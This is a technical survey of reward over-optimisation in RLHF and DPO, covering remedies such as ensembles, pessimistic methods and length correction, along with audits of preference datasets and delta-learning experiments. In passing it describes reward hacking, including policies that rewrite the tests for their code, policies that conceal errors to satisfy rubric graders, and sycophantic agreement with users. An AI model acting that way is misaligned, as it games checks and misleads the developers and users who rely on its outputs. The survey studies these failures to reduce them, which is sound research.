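Early stopping means ending training when true quality peaks. Detecting that peak requires an outside judge, and the loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor substitute. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not produce the best responses.

Even stopping at the perfect time only recovers a run's best point. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. A run with their remedy, which adjusts the update for each response, finished with a higher gold reward than that peak.

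In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. It is still a useful safeguard. When Ono and colleagues used a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed with or without their remedy. A stronger penalty (β = 0.01) was not enough by itself, as without the remedy the policy's summaries beat human-written ones only 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the SFT model.

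A policy can also go wrong while staying close to its starting point. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved this in *Sail into the Headwind* with an example that has three possible responses. Most of the data covers a good response, while a poor one appears in a single comparison, which it may win by chance. If it wins, DPO, IPO and SimPO all train the policy to raise its probability relative to the good response. With true rewards between 0 and 1, each method has at least a 10% chance of ending more than 0.15 points below the best available policy, whatever the value of β.

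### Adding an imitation loss to DPO

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) imagine an adversary that chooses a reward model to fit the recorded comparisons while giving the policy a low reward relative to some baseline responses. A policy that relies on responses missing from the data does badly, because the adversary can lower the rewards for those responses without fitting the comparisons any worse.

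Under certain conditions, the best policy against this adversary also minimises a simple loss:

loss = DPO loss − ηβ log π(baseline response)

The researchers used the chosen responses as the baseline, which makes the second term an ordinary imitation loss with weight ηβ. If training lowers both log-probabilities in the worked pair by 3, the DPO loss stays the same, but the imitation term rises by 3ηβ.

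The measured improvement was modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with the imitation term, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 150 prompts with those of a DPO model. The models won 56% and 54% of the comparisons, but the margin of error is about eight points, so either result could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

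The chosen responses stayed much more likely than under plain DPO, which the researchers present as evidence of less over-optimisation. But the imitation term trains the policy to make those responses likely, and a fall in their likelihood is often harmless.

The imitation term also cannot stop DPO from making a good response less likely when that response loses its comparisons by chance. In a second three-response example from Rashidinejad and Tian, the starting policy is already the best available, but its most likely response rarely appears in the data and loses by chance. DPO then lowers the probability of that response, and the imitation term does not help because the response was never chosen. The policy has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1 points of true reward.

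POWER-DL combines a pessimistic reward with labels that change during training, so that unreliable preference pairs gradually lose influence. In its developers' tests, it scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, which needs no AI judge, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7.1 across four set-ups, while SimPO lost between 1.0 and 13.7 points.

### Ensembles of reward models

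An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. Their scores should be similar for familiar kinds of response and differ more for unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a warning that the reward may be wrong. A developer can train the policy on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement, a method called uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). Suppose three reward models score one response 3, 3 and 3 and another 6, 5 and 1. The second response has the higher average, 4 against 3, but training on the lowest score would favour the first, 3 against 1.

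Ono and colleagues summarise two studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation in experiments with a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the policy could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared. If all three models in the example overrate long answers, they will give a padded answer similarly high scores, so there will be no disagreement to penalise.

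A more recent comparison is less favourable. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with several remedies and no KL penalty. The table shows the peak improvement in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at peak (nats) |
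|---|---|---|
| DRRO (worst-case regret) | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM (modified reward model) | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| DRO (worst-case reward) | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Both ensembles reached a lower peak reward than unprotected PPO and GRPO. However, a developer gets the peak reward only by stopping training at the right moment, and comparing peaks doesn't measure whether a remedy slows the later decline.

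Ono and colleagues compared policies at the end of training instead, and their results for UWO were mixed. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, unprotected training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%. Training with UWO gave 38.3%, which prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. On Reddit summaries, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with UWO ended with a win rate of 6.1%, far below the SFT model's 15.7%. The researchers used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which could have made each one less accurate, but larger reward models did not help in the Pythia experiment.

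### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

DRO's poor result in the table suggests that a method can be too pessimistic about uncertain rewards.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the policy with the highest average reward under the worst possible error in the proxy rewards. Suppose responses A and B have proxy rewards of 2 and 1, and the errors in these rewards add up to at most 2 points. A policy that gives each response half the time would average at least 0.5 points. One that gives A 75% of the time could average as little as 0.25, because A's true reward could be 0. DRO therefore chooses the even split, despite the evidence that A is better.

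Wang and colleagues' method, DRRO, instead minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's average reward and what the best policy would have earned under the same true rewards. For the even split, the worst regret is 1.5 points, which occurs if A is really worth 4. Giving A 75% of the time reduces the worst regret to 0.75 points. DRRO selects this policy, which still hedges but also uses the proxy's ranking.

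In training, DRRO adds a bonus to responses that the proxy scores highly but the policy rarely produces. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is likely to be less accurate farther from that point. The design of the bonus matters, since a simpler version that gave the whole bonus, at a fixed size, to one response in each group peaked at 1.17, below GRPO.

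### Pessimism without a reward model

Some pessimistic versions of DPO have good theoretical guarantees only if developers know which distribution the stored responses came from, and they often do not. The responses in UltraFeedback, for instance, came from many models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities are not public.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids this requirement. It splits the preference pairs into two or more subsets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability any policy gives each response, then rescales these values to add up to 1. A response therefore becomes likely only if every policy gives it a reasonably high probability.

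| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

This illustration leaves out a correction that makes the policies' implicit rewards comparable. A simple average would give C a probability of 0.25, but PEPO gives it 0.14 because only one policy favours C.

Nobody can calculate the minimum for every possible response, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that policy gives it. If PEPO draws B from policy 1, for example, it accepts B a third of the time and otherwise draws again. This takes longer the more the policies' probabilities differ. A faster version applies the same idea to each token in turn.

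On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With enough subsets, the win rate of the faster version of PEPO rose and then levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the starting model, this version won 76.1% of comparisons at its best point, while DPO with an imitation loss won 69.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%.

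PEPO's guarantee covers only problems with a limited list of prompts and responses, so it does not apply to language models. Splitting the data into too many subsets made the results worse because each policy learned from less data. PEPO also does not produce a single trained model, so developers have to run all the policies whenever they generate text and cannot use the result as the starting point for further training.

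### Discounting doubtful updates

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, reduces the influence of responses whose advantages might have the wrong sign, because a wrong sign would push the policy in the wrong direction.

A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. The further a response's features are from the group average, the more a small change in the weights can alter its advantage. The smallest change that would flip the sign is

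Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group average

SignCert-PO then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how large an error in the weights to allow for. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two responses are both at distance 2. The first has an advantage of 1, so Δ is 0.5 and its advantage shrinks to 0.6. The second has an advantage of 0.2, so Δ is 0.1 and its advantage becomes −0.2. The method shrinks some updates and reverses the least certain ones. The main Pythia experiment set ε so that 40% of the responses in each batch had their updates reversed.

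The table shows percentage win rates against human-written responses, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. AdvPO is an earlier pessimistic method that uses the reward model's training data to estimate that model's uncertainty.

| Method | Reddit, Pythia 1B | Reddit, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Unprotected GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
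| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO helped most when the unprotected run had gone badly. It made no clear difference to the Qwen model's summaries, where BSPO did much better. With larger policies of about 3 billion parameters, it beat unprotected training on summaries by 8.4 points for Pythia and 1.3 for Qwen. It also helped most when there was only one preference pair per prompt, and less as the researchers added more pairs.

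The method adds almost no training time, and it needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. However, if the reward model strongly overrates a response, Δ may be large, and the policy will still learn from the error.

### Correcting for length

Developers who know which feature the reward overvalues can correct for it directly. Length is the usual target. If raters' choices reflect quality plus a bonus of α for every token, subtracting α × length from the reward leaves the quality. The same correction works in DPO, as in the version that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

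loss = −log σ( margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

In the worked pair, the margin between the implicit rewards was 0.4. Suppose again that the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 60, and let α be 0.01. The correction is −0.2, so the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.60. A preference for the shorter response, despite the bias towards length, is stronger evidence of quality, so the policy has more to learn from the pair. If the lengths were swapped, the correction would be +0.2 and the loss would fall to 0.44.

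Correcting for length does not fix other errors, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length-corrected DPO can still over-optimise. The right value of α is also hard to know, and too high a value will penalise useful detail.

### Regularised reward models

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tried a more general correction. The usual reward model loss keeps falling as the gap between two rewards widens, so training inflates the model's internal vectors to produce more extreme scores. Their regulariser adds

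λ × (average reward in the batch)²

to the loss. A single extreme reward can pull a batch's average far from zero, so the extra term discourages outliers.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on an 8-billion-parameter reward model of this kind, and separately on a standard one that another team had released. The regularised model led to much shorter answers, averaging 1,337 in length compared with 2,180. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0% compared with 8.4%, and the 7% gain in the paper's abstract is the relative difference. The loss contains no term for length, so it is unclear why the answers were shorter.

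The regulariser left the reward model's total accuracy at about 70% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Hong and colleagues argue that the hard pairs matter more, citing earlier evidence that accuracy on them better predicts how good the trained policy will be.

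### Reward models that follow the policy

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, which happened with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent. Collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses directly addresses this problem.

Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining predicts that going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two, though this is an extrapolation, not a test result. New comparisons also cannot correct the raters' own biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and preserve shared blind spots.

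In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present R2M, a method that updates the reward model without new human labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal state as well as the text of each response. After every policy update, it pairs the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest in each group, and trains a small part of the reward model on these preference pairs.

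An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy trained with R2M achieved a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for the same reinforcement learning method with a fixed reward model. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 75.3% to 81.6%.

Training a reward model on preference pairs it labelled itself could easily strengthen its mistakes. If it scores lists too highly, the response it ranks first will often be a list, and training on that pair will raise its scores for lists further. A simpler version of the method, without the policy's internal state, lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%, although it helped in chat. With the full method, the reward model's mistakes did not accumulate in the Llama experiment, where its accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

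### Checks and written rubrics

A verifiable reward replaces the learned judge with a check of the output, so the policy gains nothing from a confident tone or a longer explanation. But the check covers only part of what people want. If it looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound proof. Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe policies that rewrite the tests for their code. Developers can prevent this only by keeping the policy from accessing the tests.

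Rubrics extend this idea to tasks that have no single correct answer. A rubric lists separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's main side effects, and a judge model scores each one. Developers can then see which criteria earned the points. As long as the judge follows the rubric, the policy cannot earn points for qualities the rubric leaves out.

The judge may not do so, because it is still a language model that the policy can mislead. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues note that a policy can exploit such graders by satisfying only some of the criteria or by concealing errors. Written scoring guidelines also failed to prevent over-optimisation in the earlier experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge.

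## What preference datasets reward

Remedies for over-optimisation cannot correct a preference that is already in the labels. If raters consistently choose confident answers, an accurate reward model will score confident answers highly. Several research groups have therefore audited the preference data, or the reward models trained on it, without training a new policy. Raters tend to prefer direct answers and clear formatting, but their preferences on jokes, refusals and agreement with the user conflict between datasets.

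### Who made the choices

| Dataset | Who chose | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, for Anthropic | Two replies in a conversation, judged as if the worker had written the request |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Responses from many models |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | Two responses, usually from different models |
| PRISM | About 1,400 people, who also gave demographic details | Responses from 21 models, often on contentious topics |
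| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Four responses from one model, prompted to express diverse values |

A dataset can reveal a preference only where the responses differ. If both responses in every pair are polite, the choices can't show whether raters value politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses "measurable preferences" for the differences that occur in a dataset and "expressed preferences" for those that predict raters' choices. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

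### Extracting readable features

Earlier audits usually tested features that researchers already suspected, such as length. Movva and colleagues' method finds its own features in three steps.

1. Find the differences. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the result from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
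2. Describe them. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description doesn't match its values.
3. Test them. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

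The study applied the method to seven datasets, including Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. It excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, so the results do not show how much raters value correctness on such questions.

The features explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues measured how much better than chance the features and a fine-tuned reward model each predicted preferences. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the list omits much of what drives the choices in HH-RLHF.

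Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method did not use the explanations, so they are independent evidence that it finds features people care about.

### Where the datasets conflict

The table gives some of the largest effects, in percentage points of predicted win rate.

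| Dataset | Helped a response win | Made a response lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | A neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasising sustainability (−34) |
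| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |

The datasets conflict most sharply on safety. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred responses that turned down unethical requests, while Arena's users voted against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were appropriate and the winning responses were often unsafe. This helps explain why training on Arena votes made models less safe in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. A reward model trained on Arena votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of 1,000 of these refusal pairs raised its score to 46.2%.

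Flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and Arena but counted against it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped in Arena, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature the researchers compared across datasets. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives contradictory signals about the same feature.

The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF may reflect a reasonable wish for useful answers, but a model could learn from it never to express uncertainty. InstructGPT had the opposite problem of hedging too much.

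Annotators for Community Alignment probably penalised sustainability because the rejected responses often raised it where it was irrelevant. When one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

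### Personality traits and the case of length

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start with a list of traits, such as confidence and politeness. A language model marks which response in each pair shows a trait more, and the researchers compare these marks with the raters' choices. They measure the strength of a preference as

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs where the trait differs

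Suppose the two responses differ in confidence in half of all pairs, and raters choose the more confident one in 66% of those. Chance agreement is 50%, so agreement beyond chance is (0.66 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.32. Multiplying this by the share of pairs that differ in confidence gives a strength of 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, the strongest preferences were for structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). PRISM's annotators had similar preferences for verbosity, correctness and confidence, but they favoured more polite and less casual language.

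Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. All favoured verbose responses, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. If one response had been more verbose in every pair, a strength of 0.38 would mean that the judge chose it 69% of the time, and Arena's 0.16 would mean 58%. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts do. Judges who make fewer random choices would also show stronger preferences, so GPT-4 Turbo does not necessarily give length more weight.

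Chosen responses in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found averages of 956 and 940 characters, a difference of about three words. A length correction suited to MultiPref could therefore be far too strong for HH-RLHF.

A slight preference in the data can have a large effect on the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a small tendency towards longer responses. The policy's responses can become much longer than those that raters compared.

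### Agreement with the user

Many researchers suspect that preference data makes models sycophantic because people like responses that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged both whether a response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

The analysis covered 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user made a claim. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In validation tests, the model matched human judgements about 92% of the time on whether a response agreed inappropriately. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage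 in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets and made up 70% of comparisons in Community Alignment. The preference is often largest where agreement is appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not support the simple explanation that raters reward flattery.

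This conclusion fits Community Alignment better than Arena. Arena's users favoured agreement more when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. The gap in Arena grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples, so some gaps could be off by more than ten points. Two of the researchers helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that has the best results.

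If most users in a preference dataset make valid claims, raters will often be right to prefer the response that agrees with the user. A reward model trained on these preferences may then learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

### Noisy labels and real disagreement

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels of five public datasets against a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It disagreed with the labels less often in the fifth, a programming dataset, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

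Djuhera and colleagues filter the disputed pairs out of their own training mixture as possible labelling errors. But InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another at about the same rate, so a second competent judge might well dispute this many labels. Removing every disputed pair could also discard legitimate minority preferences.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects differences in taste. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of lists. It lowered a response's chance of winning more than any other feature did, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that scores responses the same way for every user will favour lists for these people too.

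### One reward for people who differ

Majority rule does more harm when the minority has more at stake. Suppose response A uses decorative symbols and response B is plain text. Seventy of 100 raters slightly prefer A. The other thirty use screen readers that announce every symbol, which makes A almost unusable for them.

| | Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 | 6 | 5 |
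| Minority | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 4.2 | 6.5 |

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A, but the other 30% prefer response B so strongly that B is better on average. If every rater picks their favourite, A wins 70% of the comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favour. A policy trained on that reward will favour A, because the choices record which response each rater preferred but not by how much.

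People choose less consistently when they care less, so random variation in their choices can reveal some of this information. Suppose each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the table as rewards. Raters in the majority then pick A only 73% of the time, while those in the minority almost always pick B. A's overall share falls to 51%, which is still enough to give it the higher reward.

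*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) showed that a reward fitted to the choices of people with different preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards make each response's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, a response with more wins therefore has a higher reward.

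The result can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. For example, 60% of raters might rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.5 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

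B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the dataset compared only A and B, A would get the higher reward. Collecting more votes would not change either result, because neither depends on the sample being small.

A developer could instead fit separate preferences for each person. Movva and colleagues did this for the choice between paragraphs and lists, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, and improved their predictions by about 1%. They limited the adjustment to formatting because tailoring political content to each user could create echo chambers.

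### What reward models memorise

An audit of the data cannot show which of its patterns a reward model will pick up. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, leaving out a different group of users each time, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. Their measure of memorisation is

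average probability given to the rater's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

If a reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.4 when trained without it, the score is the difference, 0.5. The model has learned that particular answer rather than a rule that would predict it.

Reward models can memorise easy pairs instead of learning general rules from them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that strong preferences, where the rater scored one response far above the other, were among the best predictors of memorisation. The models became very confident about these pairs in training but did not generalise to similar unseen pairs. They suggest this happens because widening the reward gap on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the training loss.

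The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how the researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, their accuracy depended most on which of the 21 language models had written each response. They learned to favour the style of models that people usually liked, and had to memorise the cases where a less popular model won. In Community Alignment, they did poorly on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

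On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance. They predicted the rater's choice well when it was the longer or more compliant response, but had to memorise many of the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Relying on length and compliance could encourage over-optimisation, since a policy in training keeps producing unfamiliar responses.

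Sycophancy had little overall effect on the reward models' accuracy in either dataset. But the study measured associations, and five held-out runs per pair give only a rough estimate of how well a reward model generalises. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### From a pattern to its cause

Two responses usually differ in many ways, and a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard reward model lacks this common sense and may attribute the choices to any difference that fits them.

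The audits have the same problem. If informative answers tend to be long and well formatted, raters who care only about information will appear to like length and formatting. Movva and colleagues can hold length constant, but not every other property of a response. They note that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

A rater's choice may not express a stable preference. In *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from answers people give without holding a real opinion, preferences they form on the spot, and effects of how the question is asked. Agreement between raters does not rule out such effects, because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction. For example, raters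 who skim because of a tight deadline may all choose the response that looks better organised, and their agreement will make the labels seem reliable.

Researchers can test whether a pattern in the data affects the reward model by changing the pattern and retraining the model. For Community Alignment, they could add questions about the environment, where a good answer has to discuss sustainability. If the reward model then stopped penalising sustainability, the original penalty would have come from the choice of prompts and responses, not from the annotators' values.

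## Training experiments that change the preference data

Researchers have studied what models learn from preference data by training them on altered preference pairs or by tracing a trained model's behaviour back to its data. In several of these experiments, the models learned from differences between chosen and rejected responses that nobody meant to reward.

### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs of responses that are both worse than its own. They attribute the improvement to the difference in quality within each pair, which they call the delta. Developers usually look for the best chosen responses they can get.

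The first test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response.

| Training | Average headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards three, while DPO increased it far beyond anything in the data, until the model made almost every word a heading.

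The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. GPT-4o had scored responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters for the original Tülu 3 preference data, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. Instead, a small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

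| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best result matches the original recipe, but the other two small pairs test the hypothesis better. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model behind the best result was about as good as Tülu on average and much better at competition mathematics (63.1% on MATH, compared with 31.2%). The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.4 points below Tülu, yet preferring its responses to those of a weaker model still raised Tülu's score by 2.1 points.

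### Why weak pairs can help

The formula for the optimal policy offers one explanation. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, note that the reward that best explains the labels is then log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the two models' probabilities for a response. With this reward, the optimal policy is proportional to

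π_ref(y) × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/β)

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one. The model in training gives the right answer 60% of the time, model C 50% and model R 25%. With β = 1, the right answer has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5/0.25 = 1.2, and the wrong one 0.4 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the right answer a probability of 82%, higher than in any of the three models. Imitating C would instead have pulled the model in training down towards 50%.

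Geng and colleagues proved a related result for a much simpler kind of model, a linear classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its angle from the ideal direction. Preference training moves the student, the classifier in training, along the difference between the directions of the two teachers that supply its labels. The student starts to improve if

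(a_C − a_R) × (1 − a_0²) > a_0 × overlap

where a_C, a_R and a_0 are the cosines of the angles between the ideal direction and the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The overlap is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors.

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096. Unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the overlap is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student. However, if the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the condition fails once the better teacher's errors have a cosine similarity above about 0.25 with the student's. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, and the proof does not show how often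 they do.

### When delta learning should fail

The hypothesis predicts no gain when the two responses are equally good, and harm when the worse response is labelled as the preferred one. To test the second prediction, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs that each combined one of its own responses with one from a 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own responses were labelled as chosen and fell to 63.2 when they were labelled as rejected. Both changes are small but in the predicted direction.

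The gain from preference training depends on more than how much better the chosen responses are than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on 21 datasets made by pairing seven Qwen models, with the larger model's response always chosen, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gain fell below this trend when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tülu.

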